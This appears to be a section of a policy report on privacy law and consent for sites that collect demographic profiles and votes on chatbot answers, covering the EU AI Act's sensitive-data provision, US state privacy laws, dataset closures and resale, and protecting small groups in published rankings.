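The part of the package that amends the EU's AI Act has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. It addresses a conflict that van Bekkum (2024) discusses in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*. A company may need to know people's ethnicity to find out whether its system discriminates against them, but data protection law normally prohibits it from processing that information.

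The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk AI systems use special-category data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) extends this to providers of other AI systems and models, and to organisations that use AI systems. Under the new Article 4a, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, these organisations may use the data only when strictly necessary to deal with biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

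They also have to meet several conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, could not do the job.
- Technical limits restrict reuse, and measures such as pseudonymisation protect the data.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
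- Its records explain why it needed the data.

A company could plausibly rely on this provision to check whether a medical chatbot gives worse answers to people from one ethnic group. It would have a weaker case for using it to find out which chatbot Hispanic users like best, because a difference in taste is not discrimination. The provision also can't justify publishing votes alongside voters' ethnicity, since no other party may receive the data. Publishing them would need another legal basis, such as explicit consent.

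The campaign network EDRi argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the changes weaken or complicate safeguards for sensitive data. The conditions have not changed, but many more organisations can now use the exception, so regulators will have more of them to monitor.

### State laws in the US

In the US, about 20 states have general privacy laws. California residents can ask a business to show them their data, delete it, stop selling it and limit its use of sensitive information. Under California law, exchanging data for anything of value counts as a sale, so an arena that gave user data to a lab in return for free access to the lab's models might be selling that data.

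Virginia, Colorado and most of the other states require consent before a business processes sensitive data. Maryland has gone further since October 2025, banning the sale of sensitive data and allowing businesses to collect it only when strictly necessary for a product or service the person has requested. A site where people vote on chatbot answers could struggle to show that it needs their ethnicity to provide the chatbot.

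These laws generally treat ethnicity, religion and health as sensitive, but not political opinions. A site might therefore need explicit consent to record a German's party preference but not a Virginian's. Many also exempt smaller businesses, such as those that handle data on fewer than 100,000 of the state's residents. De-identified data is usually exempt too, provided the business publicly promises not to re-identify it and makes recipients accept the same duty by contract.

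### Consent, resale and closure

People can agree to share their data without understanding the possible consequences. After Li reported the re-identified interviews, Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the public release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted anonymity. It described the redactions as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the AI interviewer had told participants in the general-workforce group that nothing they said would be personally attributed to them. Li suggested withdrawing the dataset, at least temporarily, and asking participants for consent again. By 8 January 2026, Anthropic had only clarified the dataset's description.

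A sign-up form could ask separately for permission to publish group rankings, link votes to the profile, sell the data and release conversations, since people may well agree to some of these and not others. Participants in PRISM-X, for example, were more comfortable with a chatbot using their ratings than their demographics. A site that pays for votes should also pay people who decline to share a profile, because consent is hardly voluntary if refusing means losing the payment.

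If someone later withdraws consent, the site can delete its own copy of their votes, but it can't delete copies of the dataset that others have already downloaded. It is also difficult to remove one person's influence from a model that a lab has already trained on the data.

Some voting sites sell preference data. Scale AI promises not to give outside parties the votes behind its Showdown rankings, and to wait at least 60 days after collecting similar data before sharing it with them. The delay is meant to stop labs from tuning their models to the ranking. It doesn't protect voters' privacy, because a conversation can identify someone just as easily after two months.

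When Yupp closed on 15 April 2026, users downloaded their chat histories, according to YesPress. It is unclear what happened to the profiles, votes and chats that Yupp still held, or whether the AI labs that paid for its data had bought profiles along with votes. The closure would not have deleted any copies the labs bought.

A company's privacy promises can also be hard to enforce once it runs out of money, because its data may be one of the few assets left to sell. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, the data of about 15 million customers went to a non-profit led by one of 23andMe's founders. California doesn't treat this kind of transfer as a sale, so customers could not stop it by using their right to opt out of sales. A company still has duties under the GDPR after it closes, but there may be nobody left to pay a fine.

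A lawsuit can prevent even a healthy company from deleting data on schedule. OpenAI kept some users' data from April to September 2025 because the New York Times demanded this in a lawsuit, and it let only a small legal and security team access the data. A voting site can best prepare for closure or a lawsuit by deleting the text and exact profile answers as soon as it has worked out the topics and groups it needs.

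### Small groups

The people who are easiest to identify from profile data are often the ones most likely to be overlooked in a ranking. Only 10 of the 252 raters in Homan and colleagues' safety study were Indigenous. Publishing results only for groups of at least 100 people would exclude this group, and differential privacy would add too much noise for a win rate based on 10 people to be useful.

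If a study leaves out results for a small group such as Indigenous users, the overall ranking won't show when a model serves them badly, and a developer who trains on pooled votes will have little reason to fix the problem. But publishing those results puts the same people at risk of being identified, and members of a small minority may have more to lose if an employer or a hostile stranger identifies them. Merging them into a larger group protects their identities but hides how their preferences differ.

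Recruiting more members of the group, as Prolific did for HUMAINE, helps with both problems. With 1,000 people, a site could publish a fairly precise result with strong privacy protection. But many more members then have to hand over their data, including some who may have good reason to distrust whoever is collecting it. Recruiting more people also can't work when the group is tiny. If a site signed up 100 of a country's 300 heart surgeons, their colleagues could probably guess who several of them were.

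For these groups, a small separate study may be better than including them in a public ranking. Researchers could ask 30 people to judge answers to a fixed set of requests, keep the individual votes private and let participants check the findings before publication. Participants would reveal nothing through requests of their own, but the researchers would not learn how well the models handle the requests participants would normally make.
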